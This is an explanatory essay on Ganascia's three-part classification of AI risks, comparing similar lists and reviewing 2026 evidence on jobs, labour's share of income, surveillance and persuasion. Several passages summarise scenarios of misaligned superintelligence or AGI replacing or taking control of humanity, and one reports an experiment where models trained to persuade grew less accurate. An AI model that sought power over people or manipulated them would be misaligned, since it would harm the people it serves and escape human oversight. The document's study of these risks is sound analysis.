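# The three-part classification of AI risks: work, freedom and security, and the overtaking of humanity

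## What are the three categories, and where do they come from?

The three-part classification of AI risks sorts worries about artificial intelligence (AI) into three groups: that machines will take people's work, that they will take away people's freedom or security, and that they will overtake humanity. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University in Paris, set it out clearly in a short article for *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an issue of the quarterly *UNESCO Courier*. The classification has no official standing, and other writers of those years drew up similar but somewhat different lists. Ganascia was describing other people's fears, most of which he thought misplaced.

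### Ganascia's list and his answers

Most of the article is a history of the field. The list comes near the end, after a run of achievements: a program beat the world chess champion in 1997, others later beat top players of Go and poker, and machines had become better than dermatologists at recognising melanomas in phone photographs. Machines now exceed human cognitive faculties in most fields, Ganascia wrote, and this raises fears of "ethical risks" that fall into three categories. The first is the scarcity of work, because machines can do it instead of humans. The second is the consequences for the autonomy of the individual, "particularly in terms of freedom and security". The third is the overtaking of humanity, with more "intelligent" machines replacing it. (The quotation marks around "intelligent" are Ganascia's.)

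He then answered each fear in a sentence or two. He said that human work is not disappearing, "quite the contrary", but that it is changing and requires new skills. Ganascia gave no figures. Just before, he had acknowledged that automation was transforming many trades and "eventually eliminating some", so his reassurance is about the total amount of work and doesn't address what happens to a particular typist or driver.

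On freedom, Ganascia answers that AI does not inevitably undermine a person's autonomy and freedom, so long as people stay vigilant about technology intruding on their private lives. He therefore treats the danger as mainly one of privacy. He gives no answer on security. The article mentions robots that fight wars, but only as an example of what AI can already do.

Ganascia unconditionally rejected the idea that machines will overtake humanity. He wrote that they pose no existential threat, meaning no threat to humanity's survival. His argument distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Technological autonomy is a chain of material causes that runs from taking in information to making a decision; a thermostat has a little of it and a self-driving car has a great deal. Moral autonomy requires a will of one's own. In Ganascia's view, machines have only technological autonomy, so they may confuse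 and mislead people but remain subject to the objectives people have given them. He leaves unstated the assumption that a thing with no purposes of its own cannot set out to replace anybody. This assumption matters because a machine might in principle do great harm while pursuing an objective that somebody gave it.

Ganascia already had a settled view on the question. A year earlier he had published a book on it, *Le mythe de la Singularité* ("The myth of the Singularity"; Ganascia, 2017). The singularity is the supposed moment at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human reach.

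### The French wording

The French edition, Le Courrier de l'UNESCO's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), is probably closer to what Ganascia wrote, and it differs from the English in small ways that matter. In French, the progress of machines leads *certains*, "some people", to fear ethical risks. The English omits "some", so a reader can easily think that everybody shares the fears, or that Ganascia does.

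On work, the French edition has *raréfaction*, the process of becoming scarce, where the English has a state of scarcity. The English edition also has the phrase "eventually eliminating some" trades, which reads as a forecast, but the French uses the false friend *éventuellement*, which means only "possibly".

The wording on freedom and security matters more. The French text refers to consequences for the individual's autonomy, "en particulier pour sa liberté et sa sécurité" ("in particular for that person's freedom and security"). The possessives tie both to the individual, so the category has one subject, personal autonomy, with freedom and security as examples. An English reader can take "in terms of freedom and security" to mean two separate subjects, and can think it also covers national security.

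The third category is the overtaking of humanity. In the French edition, humanity "disparaîtrait au profit de machines" (would disappear in favour of machines). The English verb, "replaced", is milder, since a worker replaced by a machine still exists afterwards. Neither edition mentions domination, although later paraphrases often describe Ganascia's third fear as the fear that machines will "dominate" humanity. That is a different outcome, because people ruled by machines would still exist.

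People were already talking about AI in terms of domination in 2018, when a member of the European Parliament wrote that robots wanting to dominate the world were pure science fiction. The remark appears in the foreword to *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), the Spanish edition of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* Ganascia's own sentence covers only machines replacing humanity, but most discussion of the subject does not separate this from machines ruling or destroying it. It is therefore sensible to read "overtaking" broadly, as the concern that machines more capable than people will replace, rule or destroy humanity.

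### Fears, risks and the two meanings of AI

A risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. A one-in-ten chance that a factory closes is a bigger risk than a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same closure. By that definition, Ganascia's third category, the overtaking of humanity, is hardly a risk, since he gave it no chance of happening. Strictly, he classified three fears and considered two of them possible.

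A classification's principle of division is the single feature it uses to sort things into groups. A librarian who shelves books by both subject and author at once will find that some books belong in two places. AI risks can be divided by many features, such as what causes the harm, who suffers it, or when it arrives. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, divides them by accountability, meaning whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they intend it. Ganascia did not state a principle. The closest fit for his list is the victim, who is the worker in the first category, the individual in the second, and the species in the third.

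He did carefully distinguish between two meanings of "AI". The first is a scientific discipline, which officially began in 1956, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon held a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. It rests on the conjecture that every cognitive function, from perception to scientific discovery, can be described so precisely that a computer can reproduce it. The second is an artificial being that has intelligence and competes with humans. Ganascia regarded this usage as a misunderstanding. He traced the idea to old legends such as the golem, a figure in Jewish folklore that someone brings to life. He said that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had revived it, along with proponents of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the whole range of tasks that people can. He declined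 to discuss it further because he considered it more science fiction than science.

The fears on the list depend on different meanings of AI. Fears about jobs and privacy require only the discipline and its products, such as software that transcribes speech or picks a face out of millions. The fear of overtaking requires the rival being, so on the article's last page Ganascia had to answer a worry about something he had set aside on the first. The two meanings are also closer than he made them sound. If the founding conjecture is right, a computer could reproduce every human mental faculty, and building the rival would take little more. Ganascia himself wrote that in sixty years nothing had proved or disproved the conjecture. Distinguishing the two meanings clears up a confusion, but it does not show that nobody will ever build the rival.

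Others made the same distinction at about the same time but drew different conclusions from it. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London and one of the four essayists in the Parliament's collection, wrote that there had always been two kinds of AI, reality and fiction. The real kind was specialised software, such as the number-plate readers that police use, and Bentley thought it could no more become malicious than a gear or a spring could turn into a killer robot. Boucher (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a briefing for the same Parliament, noted that the term "AI" covers both tools for diagnosing cancer and self-replicating robots that might matter to humanity centuries from now. Boucher thought the robots were unlikely but that all kinds of AI were worth discussing.

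### Similar lists from the same years

A year before Ganascia, Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, identified three areas of concern: unemployment, lethal autonomous weapons, and the long-term risks of AI. The first matches Ganascia's category of work, and the third resembles the overtaking of humanity. Rahtz has no category for freedom and does not discuss privacy. The second area covers weapons that can decide to kill without human approval, instead of the personal autonomy that Ganascia included. Rahtz mentions oppression only as one way a malicious group might use such weapons.

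The long-term item differs too. Rahtz's bad outcomes from AGI include an errant system that consumes the world's resources while pursuing a faulty objective, which is close to the overtaking of humanity. They also include one organisation or state using AGI to assume control, in which case humans would still be in charge, though fewer of them.

Unlike Ganascia, Rahtz ranked the risks. Rahtz originally planned to put unemployment first, but changed the order after reading about self-driving vehicles. Tesla had remarked that getting a system 99% correct is fairly easy, but getting it 99.9999% correct is vastly harder. Rahtz inferred that full automation would come gradually and with warning, and moved autonomous weapons up to "perhaps the most urgent problem". On long-term risk, Rahtz was for the moment less worried about the machines than about research into their dangers getting a reputation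 for being silly.

Another version appears in the announcement of a workshop held at the European Parliament on 19 October 2017. The Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) panel had asked the speakers whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. The announcement mentions concerns that AI could threaten many jobs and take over important decisions without transparency, then cites Musk's fear of an existential threat to the human race (STOA, 2017). Of all these texts, it is the closest to Ganascia's three categories. However, its second concern is opaque decisions, and it doesn't mention privacy or physical safety. It also lists the three concerns only in passing, with nothing to suggest that the panel meant them as a classification.

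Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, turned his workshop talk into an essay. *Three papers on AI futurology* (Häggström, 2017) listed it that December as accepted for publication, and it appeared in the Parliament's collection the following March. The first risk it discusses is to the labour market. Häggström thought that truck, bus and taxi driving might vanish as occupations within perhaps twenty years, and that machines were now taking over intellectual as well as manual labour. In the extreme case he imagined, unemployment reached 100%, which he did not think had to be bad. The difficulty was getting there without unprecedented economic inequality and social unrest. Ganascia, by contrast, described people as fearing the scarcity of work itself.

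Häggström's second risk is an arms race in autonomous weapons. He quoted a 2015 open letter, which he had signed with thousands of other scientists, on how cheap such weapons would become and how soon they would reach terrorists and dictators. Personal freedom is again not listed separately. The third risk is a superintelligent AI, one that clearly surpasses humans across the whole range of intelligence, whose values do not match ours. He called this risk "more exotic and speculative" but perhaps no less real. If such an AI existed, he wrote, humanity would be in the position of chimpanzees today, whose fate depends on what humans decide. Most of his essay is about this risk, which Ganascia dismissed in a few lines.

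The other speakers did not agree with him. Bentley said at the meeting that superintelligence would not emerge, and Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who gave the main lecture, played down the military risk too.

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, two researchers on global catastrophes, wrote in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that public discussion of AI risk "tends to cluster around two poles": mild risks such as unemployment, and extinction at the hands of a superintelligent machine fixed on some random goal. This leaves out freedom and security, one of Ganascia's three categories. They criticized the clustering because they thought it hid many of the several dozen scenarios in their own classification, which sorts catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose agency is at work. Boucher (2018) named the same two extremes,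 a "job-free society" and a "human-free earth", when introducing the Parliament's essays in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*.

All of these texts discuss work and the fate of humanity, but the item between them varies. It is personal autonomy for Ganascia, opaque decisions for the panel, and weapons for Rahtz and Häggström, while Turchin and Denkenberger have no middle item. The pattern recurs but is fairly loose, and it doesn't establish a consensus, because the texts are few and not independent. Three came out of a single workshop in Brussels, and Rahtz and Häggström both drew on the 2015 campaign against autonomous weapons.

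### Old fears and the attention of the 2010s

None of the three fears was new. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings, described the fear about work in *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950. He wrote that the automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would be far worse than the depression of the 1930s. Some fifteen years later, in *God and Golem, Inc*, he judged that unemployment from automation was no longer conjecture. Wiener cared about freedom too, but as Pinker points out, the earlier book's moral criticism was aimed mostly at communism, fascism, McCarthyism and other authoritarian movements, and so at people and institutions.

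One source of the fear that machines might govern is French. In 1948 Dominique Dubarle, who wrote on science for *Le Monde*, imagined "machines à gouverner" (machines for governing) that could run human societies more efficiently than their members do. *Règne machinal*, an activist text by Pièces et main d'œuvre that is hostile to such technology, sets that column beside a 1980 *Le Monde* article in which the civil servant Louis Kalfon worried about computerised files on the population and the links between them. Kalfon's worry about databases is much closer than Dubarle's governing machines to what Ganascia meant by intrusions into private life.

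Häggström (2021) traces the modern argument about the overtaking of humanity back at least to Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, who wrote in 1951 that we should at some stage expect "the machines to take control". Turing's phrase is closer to the later talk of domination than to the disappearance Ganascia describes.

These fears received much more attention in the 2010s than in earlier decades. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and mark which hopes and concerns it expressed. Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009, and worries about losing control of AI, about its ethics and about its effect on jobs each took up a growing share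 of it. The proportion of AI articles voicing fear of lost control rose to more than three times its 1980s level.

That last finding rests on only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years, and one reader's mark was enough for a mention to count. The researchers also had no separate category for privacy or surveillance, so we can't tell from their count whether the fear for freedom grew along with the others. That fear was certainly present, since they quote a 2014 article in which scientists worry that AI may permanently displace workers, turn warfare over to robots and make "Orwellian surveillance techniques" easier to develop.

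Fast and Horvitz noted that coverage took off after a revival of neural networks, programs that learn from large amounts of data, and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California where AI researchers discussed the long-term future of their field, but they did not claim to know why it took off. The revival plausibly explains why the fears arrived together. The same techniques were soon used in self-driving cars and face recognition, so people who worried about truckers' jobs and people who worried about surveillance were worrying about the same technology. Overtaking also received separate publicity. Rahtz dates serious attention to it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in mid-2014, after which Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates publicly voiced concern between October 2014 and January 2015.

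The *New York Times* count up to 2016 found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones, but some people at the time thought the period was gloomy. Carlos Moedas, then the European Union's research commissioner, told the Parliament's technology panel that nine out of ten articles on AI were negative, according to Science Business' *Artificial Intelligence*. Extinction also takes up little of the news about AI's dangers today. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to label the risks covered by news media around the world, and found that existential risks made up about 3.5% of the total and societal risks about 31%.

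## Is AI making human work scarce?

Ganascia's first category, the scarcity of work, combines at least four fears. People fear that there will be fewer jobs, that jobs will pay less, and that the remaining jobs will be duller or harder to get into. They also fear that workers will receive a smaller share of the country's income while the owners of the machines receive more. Ganascia's reassurance that work is not disappearing addresses only the number of jobs.

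The four don't always move together. Suppose each worker at a firm produces $100 of output an hour and earns $60. AI raises the output to $120, and the firm raises pay to $66. Nobody has lost a job and everybody earns 10% more, but labour's share of the income has fallen from 60% to 55%. Jobs and pay can also move in opposite directions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research on how this depends on which parts of a job a machine takes over. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the rest, so employment in that job rises and wages fall. If it takes over the novice parts, the job demands more skill, so wages rise and fewer people have the job.

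### How automation removes and creates work

Much of the economics of automation rests on a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018 and 2019. In the model, production consists of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. For example, staff at a translation agency draft pages, check terminology and talk to clients. Once software can do the drafting, the agency needs fewer hours of human work per page. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect.

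Two effects counter this by increasing the demand for human work. The first is the productivity effect. Translation is now cheaper, so customers order more of it, and the agency needs more people to check translations and talk to customers. The second is the reinstatement effect, which comes from new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning that they are better value relative to machines than they are in other tasks. For example, the agency might start adapting films for foreign audiences, which nobody would have paid for at the old prices.

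How far cheaper output protects jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Say AI cuts both the labour in each page and the price of a page by 20%. Labour per page is 0.8 of what it was, and the number of pages sold is 0.8^(−e) times what it was. Employment is the product of the two, so it changes by the factor

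0.8 × 0.8^(−e) = 0.8^(1−e).

If e is 0.5, customers respond weakly and employment falls by about 11%. If e is 1, the extra sales exactly offset the saved labour and employment stays the same. If e is 2, the agency employs 25% more translators, even though each page takes less of their time.

The example is optimistic for workers, because it assumes that the price falls by as much as the labour does. If wages are only half of the agency's costs, or if the owner keeps half of the saving, the price falls by 10%. Employment then falls by about 1%, even with an elasticity of 2.

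Farming is the familiar case of weak demand, since people do not eat much more when food gets cheap. Accounting went differently. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, points out in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) that spreadsheets took over the simpler parts of basic accounting and made accountants more productive instead of redundant. He uses the example against the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people.

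New tasks have been an important source of work in the past. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The pace at which new work appears is less certain. In Autor's data, titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of labour by 2000, while titles added over the next eighteen years accounted for 9.9% in 2018, which suggests a slowdown. Another researcher, starting from a different catalogue of titles, put new work in 2000 at 4.4%.

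New work also may not appear where the old work disappeared. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots in local US labour markets, which found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites their later research, which attributes a significant part of US wage inequality to the displacement of people from tasks.

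### If AI can do the new tasks too

The optimistic reading of this history assumes that people will do the new tasks. If AI can adapt the films as well as draft the pages, the reinstatement effect disappears and only rising demand is left to protect jobs. But once machines do every part of the work, rising demand cannot protect jobs either, because producing more pages takes no human labour.

People might keep some work even if machines were better at everything. As long as computing power was scarce, employers would gain most by using machines where their lead was largest and leaving the rest to humans. But nobody would pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same task, and that limit on wages would fall as computing got cheaper. This restates Wiener's old remark about competing with slave labour in terms of prices. Jobs could remain plentiful while pay collapsed, except where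 customers insisted on a human.

In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40% if automation creates no new human tasks and at about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that new tasks are as productive as old ones, so they illustrate how new tasks affect labour's share but are poor forecasts. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a further danger. A firm that replaces its staff saves on wages, but those workers then spend less at other firms. If displacement outpaces new tasks by enough, the fall in spending causes more displacement. The paper acknowledges that new tasks roughly kept up with automation in the past.

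### What the employment data show

The best evidence of losses comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

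Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data to July 2025, the same gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6%.

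The gap in young people's employment between exposed and unexposed occupations opened because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more young workers. Departures fell in both groups. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it as an aid, employment is flat or rising. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, and it is hard to explain by high interest rates alone.

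But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI, and their estimates shrink when they adjust for the proportion of graduates in each occupation. Without any adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. With the adjustment for graduates, the difference is about 9 points. In another sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Either something else has gone wrong for graduates, or AI is best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Employment in the exposed occupations had also diverged from the others around the pandemic, before ChatGPT, though by late 2022 it was roughly back where it had started.

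The Budget Lab at Yale University studied the whole labour market and found little effect from AI. Its researchers tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the proportion of people in highly exposed jobs should have shrunk, but it stayed remarkably steady. The proportion of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not grow either. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the change began before ChatGPT. The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

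The two findings are compatible. The Yale researchers compare their method to a detector that would pick up a house fire but might miss a small fire on the stove. In the ADP records, 22- to 25-year-olds made up less than a tenth of employees, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers is at most about 0.6% of all employment in the sample, which would be very hard to see in a national total.

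Evidence from Denmark more seriously challenges the idea that AI caused the job losses among the young. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release. By the end of 2024, the average effect on earnings and on hours was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They found the same decline in young people's employment as in the United States, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

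If AI were replacing beginners, the decline would probably be worst where employers had embraced it. But comparing employers this way is an imperfect test. Even at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them on the job, and a firm may stop hiring because of what it expects AI to do next year. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and the American gap has kept widening since then. AI is probably part of the reason young Americans are finding it harder to start in these occupations, but nobody yet knows how large a part.

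Other figures from late 2026 also suggest slow hiring more than mass layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers who made the estimate say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain some of the shortfall. The pre-pandemic trend is also a weak guide to employment in 2026.

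Counts of "AI layoffs" deserve less weight than they get. Employers cited AI for 208,000 job cuts announced between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs tally reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). By comparison, American employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people in a single month. A separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November, and the technology itself can hardly explain such swings. Goldman also estimates that data centres have created 319,000 construction jobs beyond the industry's normal growth since 2022, though these may not last once the building stops.

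Goldman also estimates that AI takes about 25,000 jobs a month off US payroll growth by replacing people and adds about 9,000 by helping them, a net loss of 16,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). At that rate, the loss would be nearly 200,000 jobs over a year. The national unemployment rate in November 2026 was 4%.

### Lower pay and worse jobs

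The evidence of falling pay is weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted the number of young people they employed but left base pay alone. Freelancers have less protection because they agree a new price for every job. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online marketplace where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Demand for some other freelancers rose, with requests for machine-learning programming up 24%.

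People who lose a job exposed to AI seem to struggle to find another. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* summarises a study of more than 15,000 workers who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. The survey data did not include whether AI was the cause, so the bank guessed from each person's occupation and industry. Those it judged likely to have lost their jobs to AI since 2025 searched about a month longer than other laid-off workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. Before 2023, the same kinds of worker were not at a disadvantage.

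The claim that jobs are getting worse is the least studied of the four. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with active AI programmes, and 8% elsewhere, had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output. This is the reinstatement effect on a small scale, though a better AI might take over the reviewing too.

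*Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a RAND dissertation, includes interviews at hospitals about medical coding, the job of turning patients' records into standard billing codes. AI now handles the simple cases, with both good and bad effects on the coders' well-being. Newcomers used to learn on those cases, so the hospitals have a worse way of training experts even though they need more expertise than before. If the same thing is happening in law or programming, the shortage of entry-level jobs will leave those fields short of experienced workers in just over a decade, and statistics on total employment will not show the problem for years.

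### The falling share of income that goes to workers

Of the four fears, the one about workers' share of income has the most dramatic figures. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the second quarter was lower, at 52.8%, but statisticians have presumably revised it since. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, was 49.6%, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). Output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, while hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0%. As in the example of the $66 wage, workers' hourly pay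 rose slightly while their share of output fell.

Most of the fall in labor's share of US national income came before ChatGPT appeared, too early for AI to have caused it. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) covers a November speech in which Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to drop in 2001. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) includes a chart that shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Even now, only a quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to a Goldman estimate from Census Bureau data, reported by IBTimes UK. That figure is not directly comparable with earlier ones because the Bureau broadened its survey question in November 2025.

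In an interview for *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly attributed productivity gains mostly to developments older than the AI boom. Roytburg lists a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and firms holding back on hiring after the pandemic. Economists also point to weaker unions, globalisation and the growing dominance of a few large companies.

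Labour's share is also hard to interpret because some of the income that does not go to workers replaces worn-out equipment rather than going to shareholders. Computers wear out quickly, so a boom in data centres can lower labour's share before the computers replace any workers, as the economist Ray Perryman explains in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*. After subtracting depreciation and taxes, Perryman still finds that profits, interest and rents rose from about 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6% recently, so the decline in labour's share is real. He also thinks the decline is connected to the growing use of technology. That may well be right about automation in general, but it doesn't establish how much of the steep drop since early 2025 is due to AI.

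### Why economists disagree about what comes next

Forecasts differ widely, as two from 2025 quoted by Humlum and Vestergaard show. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Acemoglu predicted that over ten years AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output growth not explained by extra labour and capital. More recently, Acemoglu has put net job losses over the next five years at less than "2-4%", which is much lower than Amodei's figure but would still be millions of people.

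Bengio and colleagues describe the same split. Some economists expect AI to affect the economy modestly and change total employment little. Others argue that if AI comes to outperform people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment will both fall significantly. The two groups disagree partly about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people can, and partly about whether new kinds of human work will appear. The speed of adoption also matters, because a slower pace gives people time to retrain or retire.

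Both sides can accept the task model, but they disagree mostly about what numbers to put into it. The employment studies cannot settle this because they measure the effects of AI that still left people plenty to do. The long record of new job titles cannot settle it either, because every earlier machine left most mental work to humans.

### Was Ganascia right?

Ganascia wrote in 2018 that human work was changing, not disappearing. Eight years later, that holds up well for the total amount of work. Unemployment is low, and the most careful studies find no economy-wide loss of jobs. The new tasks in the Danish survey suggest he was also right about new skills. But his "quite the contrary" went too far. White-collar employment in the United States has shrunk since 2023, and work has probably become scarcer for 22-year-olds who want to write software or work in customer service.

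His claim is much weaker as a prediction. It holds only if people remain the cheaper choice for enough of the new tasks, and he gave no reason to think they will. If AI's founding conjecture is right and a computer can reproduce every human mental faculty, machines could do the new tasks too. At least for mental work, his reassurance would then last only as long as machines remain worse or more expensive than people.

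## Does AI threaten freedom and security, and are they one risk?

Ganascia's second category is the concern that AI will reduce people's control over their own lives or make them less safe from harm by others. He treated both as matters of individual autonomy, but he offered reassurance only about freedom, which he thought people could keep by guarding their private lives. It is hard to judge whether he was right without first defining the terms, because philosophers use "freedom" in more than one sense and almost everyone uses "security" in at least three.

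### What freedom, autonomy and security mean

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin described one kind of freedom as non-interference. People have it to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they could otherwise do. A locked cell takes it away, but a camera on a lamp post doesn't, at least until somebody acts on the footage.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this leaves something out. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, meaning power the holder can use at will without answering to the people it affects. His usual example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave still isn't free, because the master could start at any time. By this definition, the camera can reduce freedom before anybody looks at the footage, if officials may do what they like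 with it.

Autonomy is the ability to form and act on one's own choices. People can lose it while remaining free in Berlin's sense. For example, someone who sends money to a chatbot that imitates a friend's voice is free to refuse, but because they are deceived, the choice is hardly their own.

"Security" can mean personal safety, which is protection from harm by others, such as assault or fraud. It can also mean computer security, the protection of data and machines from people who have no right to read, change or disable them, or national security, the protection of a country from attack, espionage and similar threats. The three often overlap, since someone who hacks a hospital also endangers its patients. But they can conflict. A secret flaw in phone encryption might help a spy agency catch foreign agents while making every owner of the phone easier to rob. Ganascia's French wording, "sa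 sécurité", points to personal safety, but the biggest disputes of 2026 have been about national and computer security.

### Surveillance and the problem of false alarms

Surveillance used to be limited by the need for human listeners. Governments have been able to record phone calls in bulk for decades, but agencies had to choose whom to watch. A language model can transcribe, translate and summarise all the calls, then match them with location records and purchases, so an agency can choose its targets after collecting the data.

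By mid-2025 every American intelligence agency was using language models widely, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. A British source told its reporters that everyone in the UK's intelligence services had access to a model cleared for top-secret material. This is stronger evidence of access to models than of mass surveillance. Much of the early use was chatbots sifting documents the agencies already held. An OpenAI executive who used to work in intelligence complained that adoption was too slow.

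Searching crowds for faces is an older technique, and simple arithmetic shows what can go wrong with it. Suppose a million people pass through a city's stations, and ten of them are on a police watch list. The software finds nine of the ten. It also raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everybody else, which is 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000 people. The proportion of alerts that are right is therefore

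9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Officers who stop everyone the system flags will stop about 111 innocent people for each wanted person, even though the system clears 99.9% of innocent people.

Most alerts are wrong because wanted people are so rare. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about nine in a million. A second check with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first. It would wrongly flag only about one of the thousand innocent people again and would keep about eight of the nine wanted ones, so nearly 90% of the remaining alerts would be right. But if one program mistakes a man for a suspect because they look alike, the next program and the officer will probably make the same mistake.

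This search takes some freedom from a thousand people and still misses one of the ten wanted people. The police can make the software more sensitive to catch the tenth, but then it will flag more innocent people.

### Manipulation and automated decisions

Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. They say real-world manipulation with AI has been documented but is not yet widespread.

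In one of the largest experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nineteen language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to personal information about the listener made much less difference to persuasiveness than training did. This bears on Ganascia's advice about privacy, because if it holds outside experiments, someone who has kept every personal detail private is still nearly as easy to persuade as anyone else.

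People can also lose autonomy without anyone manipulating them. Bengio and colleagues discuss early evidence that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. They treat this separately from misuse, since nobody intends it. Bailey and Schneider, in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, go further, arguing that harm to "our very freedom to think" deserves more attention than Terminator-style scenarios.

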